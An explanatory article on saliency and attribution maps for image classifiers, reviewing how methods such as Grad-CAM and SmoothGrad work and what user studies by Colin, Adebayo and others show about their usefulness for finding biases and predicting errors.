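# Why saliency and attribution maps do not help people diagnose the errors of image classifiers

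## What attribution maps are and what users are meant to learn from them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "red fox", "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of internal numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the network reproduces the labels on a large collection of example images. Nobody can tell from the numbers why the network labelled a particular photograph a fox. An attribution map is a picture meant to provide part of that explanation. It scores each region or pixel of the input image by its influence on the classifier's output, usually with warm colours for high influence and cool colours for low. Researchers also call it a saliency map or heatmap, and they call the procedure that produces it an attribution method.

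Experiments with human participants only partly support the usual claim that these maps help people understand classifiers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found that maps helped people notice when a classifier relied on the wrong feature and helped them learn an unfamiliar way of sorting leaves, but did not help with a pair of animals that the classifier often confuses. Other experiments on misclassified images have also found no benefit, and sometimes harm.

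### From image to label

For an image $x$, the network computes a number $S_c(x)$, the class score, for every class $c$ on its list. The predicted label is the class with the highest score:

$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Most attribution methods start from the raw score because it concerns one class alone, whereas the probability of a class can rise just when the scores of the other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason while discussing a related technique.

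A map is therefore specific to one image, one network and one class. For a photograph of a dog beside a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" should differ. When the classifier mislabels an image (a failure case), a user can look at the map for the wrong label, the map for the right one, or both.

A toy classifier shows what the scores in a map stand for. Suppose that its "wolf" score depends on two features only, the presence of a wolf-like head and the presence of snow:

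$$S_{\text{wolf}} = 0.5 \times \text{head} + 2 \times \text{snow}$$

In a given photograph both features equal 1. The head contributes 0.5 and the snow contributes 2.0, so four fifths of the total score of 2.5 comes from the background, and the map points at the snow. Multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature is a routine way to debug linear models, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe. Snow is here a spurious signal: it goes with the label "wolf" in the training photographs but has no real connection to being a wolf. A user who sees the map has grounds to expect that a husky standing on snow will collect the same 2.0 points. (The toy is a simplified cousin of the husky-and-wolf classifier in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).)

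A deep network is not linear. The effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so the pixel has no fixed coefficient, and each attribution method computes a substitute. The choice of method hardly matters on the toy classifier, because every method below that works directly on the inputs and uses zero for "absent" returns 0.5 for the head and 2.0 for the snow. On a real network, the methods can disagree a good deal.

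### How the methods compute a map

The simplest substitute for a coefficient is a derivative. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the score in the neighbourhood of an image $x_0$ by a linear function, $S_c(x) \approx w^{T}x + b$, where

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes very slightly. The map shows the size of that rate and ignores its sign. For a colour image, it shows the largest of the three sizes for red, green and blue at each pixel. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training, produces the whole map. This is the plain gradient map, which Colin and colleagues call "Saliency".

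A derivative measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. If the toy classifier receives a wolf on grass, the snow feature is 0 and contributes nothing, yet the derivative with respect to snow is still 2. Gradient times Input corrects this by multiplying the derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$A_i = x_i \times \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, read the product of gradient and input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. (Colin and colleagues print the formula with the gradient's absolute value; Fel's later thesis has the signed version.) The maps look crisper than plain gradient maps, though some of the crispness may come from edges in the photograph. They can also miss the object that the classifier has recognised. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*,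 give the example of a black ball on a white background. If the value 0 encodes black, the product is zero everywhere on the ball, so the map can never highlight it.

Both formulas also fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it has raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, begins at a neutral baseline image $x'$, normally an all-black one, moves in a straight line to the real image, and averages the gradients met on the way:

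$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half and the distance travelled is 2, so the attribution is 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by a sum; Colin and colleagues used 80 points along the path. With a black baseline, the black ball still gets zero attribution, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero there too.

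Plain gradient maps have another defect that anyone can see at a glance. They are speckled, with bright dots scattered over parts of the image that seem to have nothing to do with the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances, and they showed it changing markedly between two versions of a picture that a person cannot tell apart. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradient maps of the noisy copies:

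$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \varepsilon_j)}{\partial x}, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond about 50 copies; Colin and colleagues used 80. The maps are cleaner, but it is harder to say whether they are also more accurate, because Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answer to compare them with and judged them largely by eye. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately show what the network does.

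Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, leaves the pixels alone and works on a late stage of the network. Convolutional networks, the kind that most of this research studies, pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. At the last of these layers, each detector $k$ yields a coarse grid $A^k$, its feature map, which records where in the image its pattern occurs and how strongly. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, then adds up the weighted grids:

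$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The $\max$ discards negative values, on the reasoning that such regions probably belong to other classes. The grid is small, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and the method stretches it to the size of the image. This is why published examples show soft blobs, which can cover a head or a patch of ground but cannot single out a whisker.

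Occlusion needs no derivatives at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded what happened to the output at each position. In one of their photographs, of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and as long as the ball remained visible the top label became "tennis ball". As a formula, the attribution of patch $i$ is the score that disappears with it:

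$$A_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with patch } i \text{ blanked out})$$

Colin and colleagues made the patch a tenth as wide as the image and moved it by its own width each time, so each map requires running the classifier about a hundred times.

Some of the experiments also use LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. Each patch's score is its coefficient in the linear model. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to that neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that for networks built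 from piecewise linear units, the basic rule gives the same result as Gradient times Input, provided the calculation includes the network's constant terms.

All of these methods aim at faithfulness, which is how much the regions a map marks influence the model's output. A map can look sensible to a person without being faithful.

### Four things a user might learn

Researchers agree less about what people should be able to do after looking at a map than about the formulas that produce it. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) complain in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the field still has no consensus on what the maps are for. They point out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions, and that most conventional methods address only the first. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, lists six goals for explanations, including trust in predictions, discovery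 of biases and anticipation of failures. The experiments on human users test four narrower abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Bias detection means noticing that a classifier relies on a feature it should not use, such as the background. In an early demonstration, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on further pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on their test images. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The case is persuasive, but the people reading the maps had invented the method, and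 no comparison group tried to find the fault without the maps.

In strategy discovery, a user who cannot tell two classes apart learns from the classifier which features separate them. Selvaraju and colleagues called this machine teaching and expected it to matter once AI became much stronger than people at a task. Colin and colleagues tested it on two plant families whose leaves non-experts cannot readily tell apart. The useful clues are details such as the veins and the leaf margin.

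The dispute centres on error explanation, which means understanding why a classifier gets certain images wrong well enough to predict its wrong answers. The inventors of Grad-CAM were also hopeful about this. They collected images that a well-known network had misclassified, drew maps for both the correct and the predicted class, and concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". But it is fairly easy to find a mistake reasonable when the wrong label and the map are both in view. Colin and colleagues use a more demanding test, in which participants study a set of images with the classifier's answers, then predict its answers on new images shown without maps, including ones it gets wrong. A method's score compares these participants' accuracy with that of people who trained without maps.

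Error flagging is judging whether a particular prediction is wrong without knowing the true label. A doctor reading a scan with a classifier's help has to do this. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trust in a single prediction from trust in a model as a whole, and error flagging concerns the former. It demands less insight than error explanation in one respect, since the user only has to accept or reject an answer. A botanist can reject a wrong plant name without knowing why the network produced it. But someone may also know that a classifier tends to confuse two species and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

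Bias detection and error explanation overlap, because a bias also causes errors. A user who notices that the toy classifier relies on snow can predict that it will label a husky on snow "wolf", and can therefore explain a whole family of mistakes. Colin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that bias detection is a special case of a failure case, but they kept the two scenarios apart so they could check their procedure against earlier work on huskies and wolves. The claim that attribution maps do not help with errors therefore needs a narrower reading than its wording suggests, as a claim about mistakes with no cause as conspicuous as a patch of snow, such as when a network confuses two kinds of fox and the map highlights the fox.

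## How to test whether an explanation helps a user predict a classifier

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict the label it will give to a new picture, including when that label is wrong. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can do this. The toy wolf classifier is simulatable for anyone who knows its two coefficients, since they can calculate the "wolf" score of any photograph by hand. For a deep network, the test is whether users predict its labels better after studying a few explained examples.

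Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two such experiments. In forward simulation, a participant receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. Both are simplified tasks for people without special expertise. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought a test in the real application, such as one with doctors making diagnoses, gives stronger evidence but is much harder to run.

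Forward simulation in this original form is flawed because the explanation may contain the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that LIME explanations include the model's predicted probability, so a participant can read off the output. They therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. They also compared showing examples with explanations to showing the same examples without them, used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, and required an answer to every question. Their 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and the models classified film reviews and income records. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved accuracy in any of the tests. LIME raised it by 11 percentage points on the income records, and a method that shows a similar known case raised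 it by nearly 10 points in counterfactual tests. The margins of error were about 9 points either way, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits.

### Why researchers do not just ask users

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what they have learned from it, though they are much easier to collect than test results. Ribeiro and colleagues collected something similar by asking participants whether they trusted a husky-and-wolf classifier before and after seeing explanations. Hase and Bansal had their students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This range does not rule out a connection between ratings and accuracy, but it gives no reason to rely on one.

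Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared useful explanations with ones deliberately emptied of content. Their 189 participants chose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming US Social Security pensions. After each practice case, everyone saw the right answer. One group also read a useful explanation, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read a "placebic" explanation, which sounded like an explanation but only restated the task, and a third group read none. Participants then took a test without any help. Their average error was 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 after placebic ones and 2.9 after none. Yet the two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the program that wrote them.

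Participants given the useful explanations clearly earned more bonus money for accuracy than those given no explanation, but their errors were not clearly smaller. Participants who did well also tended to be more satisfied with the practice session, but satisfaction did not distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. Attribution maps seem especially likely to satisfy users without helping them, because a highlighted patch over an animal's face looks like a good reason for almost any label.

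### The protocol of Colin and colleagues

Colin and colleagues adapted the prediction test to images. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. Such workers have an incentive to rush, so the team screened them three times. Participants first practised on an easy version of the task, then took a quiz on the instructions, with questions such as whether the AI is always right. Later, each test included a catch question, a picture whose answer was still available on the page. The team excluded anyone who failed at any stage from the analysis. That left 723 people: 242 for huskies and wolves, 240 for leaves and 241 for two species of fox.

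Each dataset had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups each saw maps from a different attribution method: plain gradient maps, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or occlusion. A baseline group saw no maps. A control group saw maps that did not depend on the classifier and instead marked the parts of the picture likely to draw a person's attention.

Each participant in the Grad-CAM group for huskies and wolves first studied five photographs, each shown with the classifier's label and a Grad-CAM map. They then saw seven new photographs without labels or maps and predicted whether the classifier would label each one "husky" or "wolf". They could look back at the five studied examples, because some of the students in Hase and Bansal's study had found it hard to remember what they had learned. Participants repeated this cycle three times, for a total of 15 training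 images and 21 test images.

Participants did not see the maps during the test because a map can leak the classifier's prediction. Colin and colleagues imagine a method whose map encodes only the predicted label, say a red square for "wolf" and a blue one for "husky". Participants who saw such maps during the test would predict the classifier perfectly without learning how it works. *ConSim* (2025), a later framework that replaces human participants with language models, keeps the same rule for the same reason.

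Prior knowledge is harder to exclude. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a participant who ignores it and correctly names the animal in each ordinary test image will score about 95% at predicting the classifier. For the huskies and the foxes, Colin and colleagues therefore chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and naming the animal correctly scored only 50%, the same as guessing. They did not do this for the leaves because they did not expect crowd workers to recognise the plant families. To get enough errors for the fox images, they picked the kit fox and the red fox from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because the network often misclassified this pair.

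A participant can probably score above 50% without understanding any of the model's rules, although Colin and colleagues write that any such score reflects some understanding. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, again with half of the outputs wrong. Given only the task and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations, the language models still agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Correct outputs can account for at most 50 of those 70 points, so the language models must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Presumably the same texts were difficult for both. People may also make the same errors as an image classifier, for example on a badly lit photo of a fox. A participant's score therefore means little without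 comparison to the scores of the baseline group, who are liable to make the same errors.

Comparing separate groups also helps control for learning effects. Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations, and attributed any improvement to the explanations. But participants had also seen the same examples again before the second test, which might have helped on its own. Colin and colleagues put each person in only one group. They also left out the true labels that Hase and Bansal had shown during training, arguing that these served no purpose and could bias participants.

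The control group sees maps that have nothing to do with the classifier. A colourful map might help people learn just by making them look longer at each picture. If so, the unrelated maps should help as well.

### The utility score

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for image $x$. Let $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ be the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ training images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ that of a person who has studied the same images without them. (The zero stands for no explanations; both people have seen $K$ images.) Colin and colleagues define

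$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

where the probabilities run over the test images. The true label of the image appears nowhere in the formula. A value of 1 means that the explanations brought no benefit, and a value below 1 means that people did worse with them.

In the experiment $K$ is 5, 10 or 15, depending on the session. These are the accuracies for Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, in per cent:

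| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM group | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 | 82.5 |
| Baseline group | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| Utility-$K$ | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 | |

The utility score combines the three sessions into one number. Dividing the mean accuracies gives

$$\frac{82.5}{61.6} = 1.34$$

which is the score that Colin and colleagues report. People who trained with Grad-CAM maps were about a third more accurate than people who trained without, a difference of 21 percentage points.

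The published definition instead makes the utility score the area under the curve of Utility-$K$ plotted against $K$. Joining the three points with straight lines counts the middle session twice as much as each of the others and gives an area of 13.3, or 1.33 after dividing by the width of the interval. The ratio of means reproduces 19 of the 21 scores in the published table and is off by 0.01 on the other two. It therefore matches the printed scores better, though the difference does not affect any substantive conclusion.

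The score has a ceiling that depends on the baseline group's accuracy. On huskies and wolves, perfect prediction would score 100/61.6, or 1.62. On the leaves, the baseline group averaged 75%, so no method could score above 1.33, and even a perfect explanation would have scored lower than Grad-CAM did on the huskies. Scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable. The fox baseline was about 60%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

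The score is also imprecise. Thirty people answering 21 questions each produce 630 answers per group. Even if all the answers were independent, a score near 1 on the huskies or the foxes would have a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.09. The control maps scored 0.95 on the huskies, 1.02 on the leaves and 0.94 on the foxes. These differences from 1 are small enough to be chance, though Colin and colleagues take them as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group does support the more modest conclusion they needed, that putting just any map beside a picture brings no large benefit.

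### What the test leaves out

The participants were not experts, and the groups that saw attribution maps spent an average of between two and a half and four and a half minutes on the task. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for users' knowledge of machine learning, and that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for a specialist. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that the kind of explanation people need depends on their expertise and available time, since a scientist may spend hours or days on a model's outputs. An engineer who examined several hundred maps of the same network might notice patterns that 15 examples do not reveal.

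Using only two labels also makes the task easier in one respect. A participant who suspects that the classifier will be wrong also knows which label it will output, because only one wrong label exists. A classifier for all of ImageNet could give any of 999 wrong labels. Colin and colleagues used two classes to spare participants mental effort, and they correctly note that one can recast any larger problem as one class against all the rest. But "not a red fox" is a much less informative prediction than the name of the animal the network will output.

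In another respect the task is harder than real debugging. A developer investigating failures usually knows the correct labels and can compare the mistakes. These participants saw only the classifier's answers, so someone who could not tell a kit fox from a red fox did not know which examples were errors. The participants also did not have to repair the model. Selvaraju and colleagues used what they saw in their maps to rebalance a training set of doctors and nurses, but a prediction score does not measure whether a user could do that.

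Predicting a model's answer is a different task from making a decision with its help. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two using a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food was high in fat. Each answer came with either pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. People asked to predict the AI's answer were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Other people made their own judgement with the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists, although more of them preferred the lists.

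The prediction task in that study showed the explanation alongside each question, so the result does not apply directly to the protocol of Colin and colleagues. The suggested cause could well apply, though. Buçinca and colleagues think that people avoid mental effort when they can. A prediction task forces them to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can glance at the advice and move on. If so, crowd workers whose whole job was to learn from the maps probably studied them more closely than a busy radiologist would. It would then be harder to blame a utility score of 1 on users who ignored the maps, but also riskier to assume that a score of 1.34 would hold in everyday work.

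## Finding biases and unfamiliar strategies with attribution maps

### Wolves on snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. They chose photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed its predictions for ten photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier had labeled eight correctly, but had labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations.

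Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25.

The rise in mentions of snow is more informative than the fall in trust. The students never saw a good classifier, so an explanation that made them suspicious of everything would also have lowered their trust, but it would not have led 13 more students to name the right feature. However, some of them may have noticed the snow on a second look. Twelve students had suspected the snow without any help, and no comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations.

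Colin and colleagues recreated the bias with similar photographs and the same type of network, but used their prediction test instead of asking about trust. These are the utility scores for that experiment and the one with leaves. An asterisk marks methods whose users did significantly better than people who trained without maps.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 |
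| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* |
| Plain gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13* |
| Gradient times Input | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Control maps unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 |

For the huskies and wolves, scores differed among the eight groups by more than chance would explain (analysis of variance, F(7,234) = 9.19, p < .001). Colin and colleagues report that the type of map accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores (an effect size of 0.089), which they call a medium effect. The F value alone implies about 22% of the variation between people, so the printed figure probably also counts variation between sessions. Grad-CAM (p < .001), occlusion (p = .01) and SmoothGrad (p = .034) each differed significantly from the baseline in a test that allows for the number of comparisons.

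If every participant either knew the background rule and scored 100%, or named the animal and scored 50%, the baseline group's average of 61.6% would mean that roughly 23% of its members had found the rule, and the Grad-CAM group's 82.5% would mean that roughly 65% had. Participants surely didn't divide that neatly, and the classifier may not have followed the background every time. Still, the maps seem to have helped a large share of crowd workers find the bias, while perhaps a third missed it even with the best method. Ribeiro and colleagues' students did better, but they had more training and the experimenters asked them outright how the classifier worked.

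People who saw plain gradient maps improved more with training than the baseline group, which the average score doesn't show. After five training images, they scored 53.9%, slightly below the baseline group's 55.7%. After 15, they scored 73.3% against 62.9%. With about 30 people in each group, this could be partly luck, but people may also need practice to see a pattern in the speckle.

### Telling two families of leaves apart

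Anyone can recognise snow, but the leaf experiment tested whether maps could teach people something they did not already know. Colin and colleagues picked Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae (the spindle family) because leaf shape does not distinguish the two.

The groups again differed by more than chance would explain, but the effect was smaller, accounting for about 4% of the variation (F(7,232) = 4.29, p < .001). Plain gradient maps (p = .004), SmoothGrad (p = .007) and Integrated Gradients (p = .03) beat the baseline.

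The maps helped most early on. After five examples, the plain gradient group predicted 83.2% of the labels correctly and the baseline group 70.1%. After 15 examples, the figures were 82.4% and 78.6%, so the lead had shrunk from 13 points to 4. SmoothGrad's lead shrank less, from 13 points to 8. The maps seem to have helped people see quickly where to look, and people without maps then worked out some of this from the examples. Fifteen examples are too few to tell whether the baseline group would have caught up completely.

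*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of user studies, cites two other teaching experiments in which people learned to tell similar categories apart with attribution maps as feedback. In both, they classified more accurately in a later test. This gives the leaf result some independent support, but Colin and colleagues did not ask participants to describe the classifier's strategy. A participant who knew only that the edge of the leaf mattered would have done well by comparing edges by eye.

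### Why the best method changes

Plain gradient maps were among the worst on the huskies and among the best on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features. The husky classifier uses the background, a large region that a plain gradient map breaks into scattered dots. A user cannot tell whether the dots mean "the snow" or some complicated combination of details. SmoothGrad averages away much of the speckle, while Grad-CAM and occlusion produce large blobs. The leaf classifier uses veins or margins, so fine dots are useful and a blob covers too much.

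This explanation fits the huskies better than the leaves. On the huskies, the Grad-CAM group averaged 82.5% and the plain gradient group 65.6%. On the leaves, the plain gradient group did slightly better, at 84.8% to 82.6%, but groups of 30 are too small to establish that difference. Colin and colleagues also write that people seemed to need more time to pick up the fine features from coarse maps. The Occlusion results fit this, since its users started slowly and did well in the second session. The Grad-CAM results do not, since its users already scored 81.9% after five examples. Gradient times Input also fits the explanation poorly, because its maps are as fine-grained as plain gradient maps, yet it came last of the six methods on the leaves. So there is good evidence that speckled maps can hide a large feature, but much weaker evidence that coarse maps hide small ones.

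The right method depends on whether the classifier uses something large or small, which is part of what someone looking for an unknown bias is trying to find out. SmoothGrad was the only method that clearly helped with both tasks.

### Other kinds of bug

Relying on the background is only one way for a classifier to go wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested attribution maps on four kinds of bug, using images of dogs among others:

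- The training photographs contained a spurious signal, a background that went with the breed.
- Some training photographs had the wrong label.
- Part of the trained network had random values in place of the ones it had learned.
- The classifier received images unlike any in its training set.

The maps revealed the reliance on the background but did not reliably identify the mislabelled training examples. Some methods also failed on the damaged networks. Guided backpropagation, for example, works like a plain gradient map but discards negative values at each step of the backward pass. Its maps hardly depend on the later layers of the network, so they look much the same when those layers contain random numbers.

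In the accompanying user study, people judged whether a dog classifier was fit for sale. They mostly relied on its predicted labels and made little use of the maps. Müller reports that maps led to more realistic judgements when the bug was a spurious signal, but not with wrong training labels, random weights or unfamiliar images. (The review credits this result to the same group's 2022 paper, but the list of bugs matches the 2020 one.)

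It is sensible to rely on the labels when a bug makes the classifier repeatedly name the wrong breed, since anyone who knows dogs can see the problem. Maps can help more when the labels look right but the classifier chose them for bad reasons, such as a spurious signal.

### Signals that the user does not know about

In the husky study and the 2020 bug tests, the researchers knew what was wrong before they drew any maps, but an engineer who receives a finished classifier does not. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer whose classifier detects arthritis in knee X-rays from a hospital's tag on the image. Adebayo and colleagues investigated whether explanations would reveal this to her.

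They added one of three signals to a single class of training images: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands, sorted by stage of bone growth, X-rays of knees, sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To confirm that a classifier had learned the signal, they took images that it did not assign to the marked class $j$, added the signal, and counted how often the label switched to $j$:

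$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{label}(x \text{ with signal}) = j \;\big|\; \text{label}(x) \neq j\big)$$

They called a classifier biased if this score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every signal.

They then compared maps using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. On their reading, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used it in three ways:

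- The known-signal measure takes an image with the signal and compares the biased classifier's map with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes an image without the signal and compares the biased classifier's map with the normal classifier's. A high score is bad, because the user sees nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure takes an image with the signal and compares the normal classifier's map with the biased classifier's map, or with the ideal map. A high score is bad, because the map may accuse a sound classifier.

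These are the results for plain gradient maps and the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: biased classifier and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Cause for concern: biased and normal classifiers | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| False alarm: normal and biased classifiers | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| False alarm: normal classifier and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

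When the tag is in the picture, the biased classifier's map marks it fairly well. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave similar results, and guided backpropagation scored higher, at 0.76 to 0.88. For the blur, however, no method scored above 0.35 on the known-signal measure for any of the three sets of images, so a user who already suspected the blur would have had trouble confirming it from a map.

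Attribution maps sometimes fail to highlight even a visible feature that causes an error. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers to give particular wrong labels in response to 12 planted triggers, such as a small patch pasted into the picture. They then tried 16 attribution methods on images that contained the triggers. The methods often failed to highlight the triggers, even though an investigator would not normally have such images to work with.

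The false-alarm results are at least as troubling. On the dog photographs, one method's maps for the normal classifier resembled the ideal "only the tag matters" map slightly more than its maps for the biased classifier did (0.76 against 0.71). With the other three methods, the biased classifier's maps were closer to the ideal, as they should be, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. An engineer who saw a bright tag on these maps would have little reason to conclude that the classifier relied on it.

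Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps do not reveal a signal the user does not know about, but their cause-for-concern scores support this less firmly than the paper suggests. A high score was supposed to mean that a biased classifier's maps look like a normal classifier's, so that nothing seems wrong. With the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly the range the paper calls weak similarity, so their maps did differ from the normal ones. Only guided backpropagation, with scores of 0.64 to 0.75, produced maps that looked much alike. However, the engineer has no normal classifier to compare with, and a map can look different without suggesting a hospital tag. A user study is needed to find out whether people would notice anything.

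### Two readings of one user study

Adebayo and colleagues ran such a study with 200 people. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, scores for how strongly the classifier responds to named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. These are the median ratings:

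| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Biased, no warning | Normal, warning | Biased, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues interpret this as a failure. No group clearly rejected the biased classifier without a warning, since a median of 3 is the middle of the scale. Once warned, only the people who saw concept scores rejected it. The median rating from people who saw SmoothGrad maps was 3 whether or not they knew what to look for.

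Müller counts the same study as evidence that maps help people detect bias, because participants who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier. Müller also mentions that these participants did not fully reject the classifier and that the researchers thought the maps had limited value.

Both readings fit the ratings because they use different standards. SmoothGrad maps helped compared with predictions alone. Unwarned participants who saw only predictions rated the good and the bad classifier equally, while those with maps rated the bad one a point lower, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. Participants who saw influential training images rated both classifiers 3, plausibly out of general suspicion, but the lower rating with maps does not look like that. Still, the check is meant to keep defective classifiers out of use, and a lukewarm rating would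 not reliably do that, so Adebayo and colleagues are right by that standard.

The study is weaker evidence about experts than it implies. It describes the participants as practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the subject. Professional developers might have found the maps more useful. Müller cites interviews in which such developers describe using maps to form and test guesses about what a model relies on. The interviews also revealed a bad habit of ending the search after a few maps had turned up one apparent problem.

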